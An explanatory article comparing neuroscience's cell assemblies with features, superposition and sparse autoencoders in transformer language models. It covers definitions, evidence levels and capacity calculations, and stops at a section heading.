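# What Neural Assembly Research Suggests About Features and Superposition in Transformers

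## Background: neurons, assemblies, features and superposition

A neural assembly is a group of neurons in the brain that tend to fire together. Neuroscientists think the group acts as a unit, perhaps to carry a memory or a concept. In interpretability research, which studies how trained artificial networks produce their outputs, a feature is a property of the input or of the computation that a network represents, such as a passage being in Arabic script or a bracket still being open. Both ideas address the problem that a single neuron, in a brain or in an artificial network, often responds to several things, so researchers cannot learn what the whole network represents by studying its neurons one at a time.

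Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues, for example, recorded from monkeys as they reached and grasped. They found single neurons whose firing carried information about arm position, velocity and grip force at once. The image-recognition network Inception v1 has a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a small language model at the AI company Anthropic, cites that neuron as a reason to look for a better unit of analysis. By then, neuroscientists had been looking for units larger than the single neuron for decades.

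### What each field can observe

Brain neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. An electrode picks up the spikes of nearby cells, and software sorts them by shape into putative neurons. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) pooled recordings from twelve laboratories, made with 699 insertions of Neuropixels probes (thin silicon needles with many recording sites) in 139 mice. Sorting gave 621,733 units, but some of these mixed signals from several cells, and strict quality checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, about 108 per probe. Most recordings used two probes at a time, so a typical session followed about 200 well-isolated neurons in a brain that has tens of millions. The hardware keeps improving, though it still records only a sample of the brain's neurons. *Neuropixels 1536 Channel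 Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication* (Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,072 channels from two probes and decoded movements from more than 20 brain regions.

The other common method is calcium imaging. Neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the cell spikes, and a microscope records the glow. Imaging can record many neurons at once and return to the same ones later, but the signal is a delayed and smoothed version of the spikes. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods in the same part of mouse motor cortex during the same task, though in separate experiments. With electrodes, 31% of neurons were more active in one kind of trial at first and in the other kind later. With the slower of two calcium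 indicators, only 4 to 5% showed this switch, and algorithms that try to infer the spikes from the glow recovered at best about half of what was missing. A neuroscientist who groups neurons by their activity could therefore get different groups from different instruments. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) also concludes that neither method gives complete, unbiased information about a population.

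A researcher studying an artificial network can read every activation (the value of each unit on a given input) and every weight (the strength of each connection) without measurement noise, and can run the same input repeatedly. Bricken and colleagues ran their model on 40 million passages of text and collected about ten billion snapshots of one layer, each containing the values of all 512 neurons. They could also set any quantity to zero and rerun the model. Even with complete data, they still had to work out which units to look at. Neuroscientists face a similar problem, though their measurements are much more limited.

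### The parts of a transformer

Current large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it, in two steps that in the common design (leaving out a rescaling) are

$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x, \text{vectors at other positions}), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

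Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* that a layer's output is the sum of all the changes up to that point, because each layer only adds to its input.

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the other tokens (only the earlier ones, in a model that predicts the next token) and adds a weighted mix of information from them. The MLP, or feed-forward sublayer, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to the original length. The function is often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry in the longer list, after the nonlinearity, is an MLP neuron. The model in *Towards Monosemanticity* has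 a single layer, with a residual stream of 128 numbers and 512 MLP neurons.

The difference between MLP activations and the residual stream matters for any comparison with brains. The ReLU acts on each MLP neuron separately, which makes each neuron a special direction in activation space. The residual stream has no such step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains the consequence for word vectors. Applying an arbitrary invertible transformation to the vectors and undoing it in the weights that follow leaves the model's behavior unchanged, though every coordinate now means something else. The same reasoning applies to the residual stream. So it makes sense to ask what an MLP neuron responds to, as one would ask about a cell in cortex, but the individual coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary.

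### Assemblies, and three kinds of code

The psychologist Donald Hebb introduced the idea of the cell assembly in *The Organization of Behavior* (1949). He proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger. Cells that are often active together would come to excite one another and form a cell assembly, a diffuse structure "capable of acting briefly as a closed system". Activity in some of its members could then activate the rest, which researchers now call pattern completion. Hebb also expected one cell to take part in several assemblies. His proposal combines a claim about coding (groups of cells represent things) with a claim about wiring (learned mutual excitation holds the group together). Neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the proposal a group must satisfy to count as an assembly. Only the coding claim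 has an obvious counterpart in a transformer, because MLP neurons in the same layer are not connected to each other.

How a group of neurons represents a concept depends on how many of them are active at a time. The table shows which of eight neurons, numbered 1 to 8, fire for each of three concepts under three codes.

| Code | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sparse | 1, 4 | 4, 6 | 2, 6 |
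| Dense | 1, 2, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 5, 8 | 2, 3, 7, 8 |

In the local code, each concept has its own neuron. This is easy to read, but eight neurons can represent only eight concepts, and if neuron 1 dies, the code can no longer represent a cat. A sparse code activates a small fraction of the neurons at any moment. If each concept activates two of the eight neurons, there are 28 possible pairs, but some pairs share a neuron. Someone who recorded only neuron 6 would find that it responds to dogs and to cars, for no apparent reason. Overlap also causes false readings. A cat and a car together activate neurons 1, 2, 4 and 6, which include the pair for dog. In a dense code, about half of the neurons are active for each concept. Eight neurons have 256 on-off patterns in all, but the patterns become ambiguous as soon as two concepts occur together. In the table, any two concepts together activate all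 the neurons of the third. A sparse code has fewer possible patterns than a dense one, but several patterns can be active in the same neurons at once and usually still be read correctly.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

An artificial neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. In the standard example, from Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a single MLP neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

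The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that a network stores each feature along a direction in activation space, called its feature direction, and that the activation vector is the sum of all active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. If the directions had to be at right angles, a layer with 512 neurons could hold at most 512 features. In superposition, the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap somewhat. Reading one feature then picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own, an error called interference.

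In a simple example, three features share two dimensions, and their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the projection of the activation vector onto its direction. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the output matches the original feature strengths. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so after the ReLU the two active features are recovered at half strength. When all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme works if features are rarely active at the same time, that is, if they are sparse.

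Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn such arrangements. They trained networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were often active, the networks represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, the networks stored more than two, with some interference between them. These were toy models trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalize to real networks.

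Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons (neurons with several meanings), because directions that outnumber the neurons cannot each have their own neuron. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so they are weak evidence for it by themselves. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model can identify the next token a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss (the penalty that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, although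 no superposition is involved.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features do lie in superposition, the task is to recover a large set of directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues use

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d,$$

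and train it to minimize, on average over the data,

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

Here $x$ is a vector of activations from the frozen language model, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The list $f$ holds the activations of the dictionary's units, called latents. The encoder matrix $W_e$ computes them, and each column of the decoder matrix $W_d$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. The vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. The first term of the objective is the squared error. The second adds up the latents' activations, none of which can be negative, and so pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. The columns of $W_d$ have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

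Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on eight billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. Many researchers also call the latents features. A separate word is useful because a latent may not match anything the network uses, and sparse autoencoders have known failures. The training objective includes no term for meaning or for the model's predictions.

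One latent responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, which is evidence that the model uses this direction. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way. The neuron whose activity follows the latent most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

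This latent only partly resembles an assembly of MLP neurons. Its direction has sizeable weights on a group of 27 neurons, but the three largest weights are negative, meaning that Arabic script goes with lower activity in those neurons, whereas the members of an assembly fire together. Most latents also aren't confined to a small group of neurons. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, found that a single neuron accounted well for 4% of the directions and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The remaining 92% were dense across the layer, so a code that is sparse in its latents can still be dense in its neurons.

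### From visual cortex to language models

The mathematics of the sparse autoencoder comes from the study of vision and predates the transformer. It is the one clear case of a method that moved from research on how the brain encodes information to research on language models.

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain the simple cells of primary visual cortex, each of which responds to edges or bars at one place, one orientation and one scale. They treated an image $I(x,y)$ as a weighted sum of building blocks $\phi_i(x,y)$ with weights $a_i$, and looked for the blocks that minimize

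$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i \phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is again the squared reconstruction error. In the second, $S$ is a function that penalizes activity and $\sigma$ is a scaling constant. One of the functions they tried for $S$ was the absolute value, which gives the same penalty as in the sparse autoencoder.

They trained 192 building blocks on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. Most blocks became small, oriented and tuned to one scale. They were on average 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for the receptive fields of real simple cells, and they responded to a somewhat narrower range of scales than the cells did. Principal components analysis, which looks for mutually orthogonal components that capture as much variance as possible, gave patterns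 that spread over the whole patch and mostly resembled no known cell. Sparseness was therefore enough to explain the main spatial properties of simple cells, but it did not explain other properties, such as their preference for one direction of motion. The sequel, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, as superposition requires.

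Later researchers applied the same algorithm to language models. In the 1996 model, the sparse units represent neurons and the data are images, so the model is a theory of what neurons do. In the later work, the data come from the language model's neurons, and the sparse units are a description added by the analyst. The success of the 1996 model is therefore no evidence that the algorithm finds real units in language models.

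The first language data were word embeddings, vectors computed for each word from the words that appear near it in text. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues compared sparse, non-negative word vectors with dense ones from singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to compress a table of word counts. In one test, people saw the words that scored highest on one dimension, mixed with one word that didn't belong, and tried to pick out the odd one. Precision was 46.33% for the SVD vectors and 92.33% for the sparse ones. Sparseness made the dimensions far easier for people to interpret, but the two kinds of vector predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well.

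*Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which Olshausen co-authored, split word vectors into more elementary factors. The vector for "apple", for example, combined factors for fruit, dessert and mobile technology. Two years later, Yun, Olshausen and colleagues applied sparse coding to all the layers of BERT, a 12-layer transformer. One of their factors picked out "left" as a verb. At layer 0, the lowest, its average activation was no different for the verb than for other uses of the word. By layer 2, its activations for the verb were largely distinct from those for other uses. By layer 4, its activation alone separated them about as well as a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech (F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 96.5 and 96.3).

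*Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, traces them to work from the early 2010s in which they learned edges from images. Researchers applied them to language models in 2023, after Elhage and colleagues had recommended dictionary learning as a way to undo superposition. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained them mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and described the task as equivalent to the problem that Olshausen and Field had posed in 1997. They had a language model write a description of each latent and then predict from the description where the latent would be active. In the early layers, latents were easier to interpret by this measure than principal components or single coordinates. The advantage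 shrank with depth and almost disappeared by the last layer.

*Towards Monosemanticity* followed a month later. Bricken and colleagues had tried several classic sparse coding methods, which search for the best set of active units separately for each input, as the 1996 model does. They chose the autoencoder, which computes its latents in a single pass, partly because it scales to billions of examples and partly because they worried that the stronger methods might recover features that the language model itself cannot extract from its activations. The basic design is still in use. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes an encoder and a decoder trained with a sparsity constraint on the activations of a frozen model.

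## How each field defines its unit

Neuroscientists use at least three definitions of an assembly, and interpretability researchers use at least four definitions of a feature. A group of neurons or a direction can meet one definition but not another, so a comparison between brains and transformers has to begin with how each field defines its unit.

### Assemblies: wiring, statistics and readers

Hebb defined an assembly by its wiring. Its members are connected strongly enough for a few active cells to "ignite" the rest, in the words of *Controlling neuronal assemblies*. Hebb was motivated partly by the fact that memories last and that cognitive functions often survive a substantial loss of neurons. To apply the definition strictly, a researcher has to show both the connections and the ignition, but spike recordings don't show either directly.

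Two neurons, X and Y, can fire together without being connected. Sakurai, Osako and colleagues (2018) explain in *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research* that a third neuron, Z, can cause this by sending output to both. They doubt that one such neuron could do this alone, because a spike at a typical cortical synapse makes the receiving cell fire only a few percent of the time. Precise synchrony between X and Y more likely means that many unrecorded neurons are firing in synchrony too. It is therefore evidence of a larger coordinated group, but little evidence of a connection between X and Y.

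Many experimenters therefore use a statistical definition, under which an assembly is a set of neurons that fire together more often than they would if they were independent. *Out of the single‐neuron straitjacket* (Londei, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have applied the word loosely, to everything from perfect synchrony to sequences of spikes spread over hundreds of milliseconds. Some researchers group neurons without looking at their coordination. On this point, the paper draws on Panzeri and colleagues' distinction between an independent population code, which is the information available from many neurons when one ignores how they interact, and a structured correlated code, whose function depends on the correlations themselves. Ten neurons that each give a weak, independent hint about a sound make a useful population code, but they are not an assembly even in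 the statistical sense.

See, Atencio and colleagues (2018), in *Coordinated neuronal ensembles in primary auditory cortical columns*, found groups of neurons that meet the statistical definition but declined to call them assemblies. They recorded from the auditory cortex of anesthetized rats and looked for neurons that repeatedly fired within the same 10 milliseconds. One recording of 38 neurons contained nine such groups, with two to six members each. Neurons with similar tuning might fire together because they respond to the same sound. To test this, the researchers played one ten-minute noise 15 times and built artificial recordings in which each neuron's spikes came from a different repetition, which kept the influence of the sound but removed any other coordination. The artificial recordings contained fewer and smaller groups, so shared tuning could not explain all of the synchrony.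 Still, the researchers had not linked the groups to behavior or recorded the neurons outside the column that might respond to them, and they chose the name "coordinated neuronal ensembles". Wider time windows also gave fewer and larger groups.

Their control, which mixes neurons from different repetitions, has no counterpart in a transformer. A trained model computes the same activations every time it receives the same text, so the mixing would change nothing. When two MLP neurons are active together, the input always accounts for it, so the statistical definition cannot separate coordination from shared tuning.

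*Neural syntax* (Buzsáki, 2010) proposed a third definition, which identifies an assembly by its effect on a downstream reader. A reader is a mechanism that responds to a group's activity with an output of its own. The simplest example is a neuron that fires a spike. Neurons form one assembly if their spikes arrive within the reader's integration window, about 10 to 30 milliseconds for the principal cells of the waking cortex, and together make it fire. The members need not be connected to each other, and connections alone are not sufficient. In Buzsáki's illustration, one reader fires when neurons 1, 5 and 9 fire together and another fires when 2, 6 and 10 do, although the first reader may also receive synapses from 2, 6 and 10. A slower reader can join several such groups into a longer unit.

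For fifteen years this was mostly a theoretical proposal. Pompili, Todorova and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and “reader” neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics*, using electrodes in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala, a region involved in fear, of four rats. They found groups of neurons that fired synchronously during sleep and called them only "candidate" assemblies. In 347 cases, an amygdala neuron fired 10 to 30 milliseconds after a prefrontal group more often than chance would predict, and they found 502 cases in the other direction. These "reader" neurons responded more strongly to a group than the sum of their responses to its individual members. They also responded more when two members fired once each than when one member fired twice, as long as the spikes were less than about 25 milliseconds apart. After the rats learned to fear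 a stimulus, prefrontal neurons changed their responses to amygdala groups more often than after control sessions.

These results show that groups found by synchrony can also satisfy the reader-based definition. They do not prove that the groups cause the responses, because Pompili and colleagues did not switch any group on or off. A third region could in principle drive both the group and its reader, with a short delay between them. No existing tool can silence an arbitrary set of neurons just before they fire together.

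### Features: properties, directions, latents and used units

In the oldest of the four definitions, a feature is an interpretable property of the input, such as a curve in an image or a famous person's name in a text. Elhage and colleagues started from such properties but said they had no satisfactory definition of a feature. Their preferred working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron. This definition no longer refers to what people find interpretable, but it is hard to apply because the larger network usually does not exist.

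Other researchers define the feature as the direction itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a direction $v$ as a feature if the projection $v^{T}a$ of the activations $a$ varies systematically with some property of interest. It notes that the word is also used for neurons and the nodes of circuits, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Defining features as directions gives researchers something to measure, but a single direction may not be enough for features that need several dimensions.

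In much practical work, "feature" means a latent of a sparse autoencoder. Latents are easy to count and inspect, but a different dictionary can divide the same activations differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that latents are underdetermined as mechanisms, because the activations alone do not determine which decomposition is right. It is also unclear which part of a latent should count as the feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that each latent has an encoder direction, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder direction, which writes to it. Most earlier researchers identified the feature by the decoder direction alone, but either direction can be interpretable without the other.

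The most demanding definition requires the network to use the unit. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a feature is a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. The causal condition matters because the inputs that activate a latent show what it seems to represent, but not the effect of changing it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) adds that this effect can differ between contexts. A successful intervention also does not show that a researcher has found the whole representation. For example, a direction that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests may be one of several places where the model encodes refusal.

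### Superposition and the rotated code

Superposition also has more than one definition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, adopt one from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Let a layer with $m$ dimensions store $d$ features with values $f_1, \dots, f_d$ along directions $w_1, \dots, w_d$, so that the activation vector is

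$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i w_i .$$

A decoder $\psi$ is any function that estimates the feature values from $h$. Its score on feature $i$ is

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i - \psi(h)_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[f_i]},$$

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that always guesses the average. A set of features is in superposition, for a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, if two conditions hold:

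1. The direction of every feature in the set overlaps with that of at least one other, meaning that their inner product is not zero.
2. A single decoder reaches $R_i^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$ for every feature in the set.

Whether the second condition holds can depend on which decoders are allowed. Shi and colleagues distinguish linear decoders (a weighted sum plus a constant), linear decoders followed by a nonlinear function such as ReLU, procedures that search for the sparsest explanation of $h$, and arbitrary functions. The encoder of a ReLU sparse autoencoder belongs to the second class. A ReLU decoder can recover two sparse features from one dimension, which no linear decoder can do. A feature is in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover it, and in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can.

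In linear superposition, some of the overlap between correlated features improves reconstruction instead of adding error. Prieto and colleagues trained small autoencoders to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. When the compression was tight, or when training penalized large weights, words that tend to occur together received similar directions, and the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas".

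Klindt and colleagues use a weaker definition, which doesn't require the features to be recoverable. A representation is in superposition if it is a linear function of the features and at least some pairs of feature directions are not orthogonal. For example, a thousand features that all vary continuously and independently, represented linearly in two dimensions, would meet this definition but not the survey's, because no decoder could separate them.

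Neither definition of superposition requires more features than dimensions, although most researchers explain the term that way. For example, two features in two dimensions could have the directions $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which are 60 degrees apart. A linear decoder recovers both exactly, with $f_2 = 2h_2/\sqrt3$ and $f_1 = h_1 - h_2/\sqrt3$. Both definitions count this as superposition, even though the layer could store just as many features at right angles. To identify layers that store more readable features than they have dimensions, Shi and colleagues introduce the packing degree, which is the largest number of features that meet both conditions, divided by the number of dimensions. It is above 1 only in such layers, and it is 1 in this example.

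All these definitions concern the angles between feature directions and not the responses of neurons. A simple rotation shows why. Suppose that two features each have their own neuron, and turn both directions by 45 degrees. The neurons' activations become

$$n_1 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The feature directions no longer line up with the neuron axes, so each neuron responds to both features and both neurons are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the two directions are still at right angles and one can recover the features without interference as $f_1 = (n_1 + n_2)/\sqrt2$ and $f_2 = (n_2 - n_1)/\sqrt2$.

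In an MLP layer with ReLU, or in a brain, the rotated code works only if the first neuron has some baseline activity that the second feature can lower. In the example, the second feature pushes that neuron below zero, but neither a ReLU output nor a firing rate can be negative. Without a baseline, all the weights would have to be positive or zero, and two such directions can be orthogonal only if they share no neurons.

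Mixing two inputs in one neuron can also be useful for computation. Because $xy = \tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big]$, a network can multiply $x$ and $y$ using neurons that respond to $x+y$ and to $x-y$. These neurons look polysemantic to an observer who tests $x$ and $y$ separately. One could equally say that the network's features are the sum and the difference, and that the observer tested for the wrong features.

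### Six levels of claim

Researchers mean different things when they report a feature, so Shi and colleagues sort these reports by the evidence behind them. The table pairs their six levels with the closest evidence one could have for an assembly.

| Level | What a researcher has to show about a feature | Closest evidence for an assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some decoder predicts the feature better than a predictor that ignores the activations | The group's spikes carry information about a stimulus |
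| 2. Accessibility | A decoder from a stated class recovers the feature within the tolerance | A simple readout recovers the stimulus from the group |
| 3. Identification | The feature direction itself can be found from the activations, up to order, sign and scale | An algorithm finds the members from their joint firing (statistical definition) |
| 4. Functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations | None of the three definitions asks for this |
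| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behavior through the claimed pathway | Activating the group makes its reader respond (reader-based definition) |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of interventions to which nobody fitted it | The connections predict which members will ignite the rest (wiring definition) |

A higher level does not necessarily include the ones below it. A decoder may recover a feature's values even though the data do not determine its direction, which satisfies level 2 but not level 3. An autoencoder's reconstruction may preserve a model's behavior without reproducing the original computation, which satisfies level 4 but not level 6.

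Assembly researchers often attempt level 3 before level 1, because a statistical definition lets them find a group before knowing whether it represents anything. Researchers using sparse autoencoders do the same with latents. In both cases, getting the same groups repeatedly doesn't show that they have been correctly identified. When See and colleagues split their recordings in two, about 96% of the components from one half had a significant match in the other. This rules out chance groupings, but a method that mixed two real groups in the same way each time would also produce matches. Hebb's definition fits the levels least well because it concerns connections among the members of a group. MLP neurons in the same layer aren't connected to each other, so only the other two definitions can be used for transformers.

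### Does a feature need a reader?

The reader-based definition could exclude latents that match nothing the network uses, because it would count a latent as a unit only if something downstream responded to it.

Many latents may fire but have little effect on the model's output. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) compared sparse autoencoders of different sizes on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, and used gradients to estimate how strongly each latent affects the output. When the dictionary became 64 times larger, the number of latents that fired rose from 15,973 to 249,566, while the number with an effect above a fixed cut-off rose only from 328 to 1,427. The finding is the much slower growth of the second number, since the starting figure of 328 follows from Sarkar and Deka's decision to set the cut-off at the top 2% of the smallest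 dictionary.

But a latent can score low without being unused. Large dictionaries tend to split one feature into several latents, each of which may fall below the cut-off even when their joint effect is large. The score is also an average over 200 passages of ordinary text. Sarkar and Deka kept about the same number of latents active at once in every dictionary, so a typical latent in a larger dictionary is active less often, and its average falls even if its effect when active does not. The results are therefore consistent with many latents being unused, but also with many mattering only rarely or only together.

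The test can also be too permissive. When Sarkar and Deka replaced the trained encoder with a random projection, about nine times as many units passed the cut-off. Almost any sizeable change to the residual stream affects the output, so having an effect is not enough to make a random direction a feature. A definition based on a reader therefore needs a second criterion, such as the predictiveness that *Understanding AI from the Inside* requires.

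The more basic objection is that the unit then depends on the reader one chooses. Buzsáki accepts this for the brain, writing that whether two sets of active neurons belong to the same assembly is "not inherent" in the neurons. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what a layer contains, because a poor choice of reader hides units that another reader would reveal.

Liu and Deng tested the latents of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in two ways. They first counted a latent as meaningful if its write direction favored a coherent set of words in the output vocabulary. Almost no latents in the early layers passed this test, but more than half in the last layer did. They then compared each latent's read direction with the vectors through which words enter the model. Many latents in the early layers passed this second test, but almost none did after the first third of the layers.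 A latent that fails both tests may still do something, because the attention heads of the next layer also read the residual stream, and a latent can change which positions they attend to without favoring any particular word.

The final readout is an especially poor choice for the middle layers of a model. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports on nine small GPT-2-style models that differed only in their random starting point. Through most of the layers, computation took place in directions roughly orthogonal to those the vocabulary readout uses, and only the last few layers turned the result toward the output. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) concludes that output-based measures will undercount computation in the other directions. This applies most directly to methods that project a middle layer straight onto the vocabulary. Sarkar and Deka's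 gradients pass through all the later layers, so they can detect a latent that affects the output indirectly.

In a transformer, a researcher can list the possible readers, which are the later attention heads, the later MLP neurons and the final readout. All of them take input from the residual stream through known weights. Pompili and colleagues, by contrast, could look for readers only among the neurons they had recorded in two regions. Dependence on a reader is therefore less of a problem in a transformer than in a brain, provided that a claim about a feature specifies the reader, the kind of text and the size of effect that counts.

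In Pompili and colleagues' rats, reader neurons responded differently when two members of a group fired once each than when one member fired twice. This collective response made the groups look like units, and a transformer's readers lack it. An MLP neuron adds up its weighted inputs before applying its nonlinearity, so if two inputs have equal weights, it responds identically whether both have an activation of 1 or one has an activation of 2 and the other 0. Such a reader picks out a direction and a threshold along it, but not a group whose members have to be active together.

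## Theory: how many overlapping patterns a population can hold

Overlap lets a population hold more patterns than it has neurons, but it also causes errors when the patterns are read. Theorists have calculated the size of these errors for assemblies, treated as sets of neurons, and for features, treated as directions. The formulas below use lower-case letters for assemblies ($n$ neurons, $k$ in each assembly) and capitals for features ($N$ features, $K$ of them active at once, in a layer with $M$ dimensions).

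### Random sets and random directions

Take 10,000 neurons and let each assembly be a random set of 100. Any member of one assembly belongs to a second one with probability $k/n$, or 1%, so two assemblies share on average

$$k \cdot \frac{k}{n} = \frac{k^2}{n} = 1 \text{ neuron}.$$

*When shared concept cells support associations* (Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues, 2021) uses the same formula for the overlap expected by chance. It cites an estimate that a concept activates about 0.23% of the neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. When the code is that sparse, two random assemblies share almost none of their neurons. The number of possible sets isn't a constraint either, since there are more than $10^{241}$ ways to choose 100 neurons out of 10,000.

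Assemblies are harder to tell apart when many are active together. With 50 active at once, about 40% of all neurons fire, so an inactive assembly has about 40 of its 100 members firing, give or take 5. An active assembly has all 100. Among a million random assemblies, the highest count for an inactive one would be about 63. A reader that had each assembly's membership list and counted an assembly as active only when at least 80 of its members fired would therefore rarely make a mistake, even though each neuron would belong to 10,000 assemblies.

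For features, take a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine between two random directions is zero on average and typically about $1/\sqrt{M} = 1/64$, or 0.016, in size. If all directions $w_i$ have length 1, projecting the activation vector $h$ onto one of them gives

$$\langle w_i, h\rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle f_j .$$

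When $K = 50$ other features are active at strength 1, the interference is the sum of 50 terms, each with random sign and a typical size of 0.016. Their variances add up to $K/M$, so the typical error is $\sqrt{K/M} = \sqrt{50/4096} \approx 0.11$.

| | Assemblies as sets | Features as directions |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 10,000 neurons, 100 per assembly | 4,096 dimensions |
| Overlap of two random patterns | 1 neuron in 100 | Cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative |
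| Reading of an inactive pattern while 50 others are active | 40 of 100 members, ± 5 | 0 ± 0.11 |
| Reading of an active pattern | 100 of 100 members | 1 ± 0.11 |

If a network represents patterns as sets of neurons, a shared neuron can only make an inactive assembly look more active, so the errors from overlap add up. Errors between feature directions can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel. A network that uses sets therefore has to subtract the expected overlap. Gastaldi and colleagues do this in their model by choosing connection strengths that average zero across the population.

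A typical error of 0.11 is small for any one feature, but among a million features a few errors will be much larger. If a reader counts a feature as present whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, it will wrongly count about three of a million inactive features on a typical input, alongside the 50 active ones. At a threshold of 0.6, it wrongly counts an inactive feature about once in 35 inputs, and it misses an active feature less often than that. A ReLU with a negative offset applies such a threshold. The threshold works here because every active feature has strength 1. A feature active at strength 0.1 would be too weak to distinguish from the errors.

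A better arrangement of the directions would not reduce the average error much. Shi and colleagues review a classical result that the mean squared overlap of $N$ unit-length directions in $M$ dimensions is at least $(N-M)/(M(N-1))$. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is almost exactly $1/M$, the value for random directions. Careful placement can only make the overlaps more even. Among the half a trillion pairs formed by a million random directions, the largest cosine is about 0.11, seven times the typical one.

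### How few dimensions could be enough

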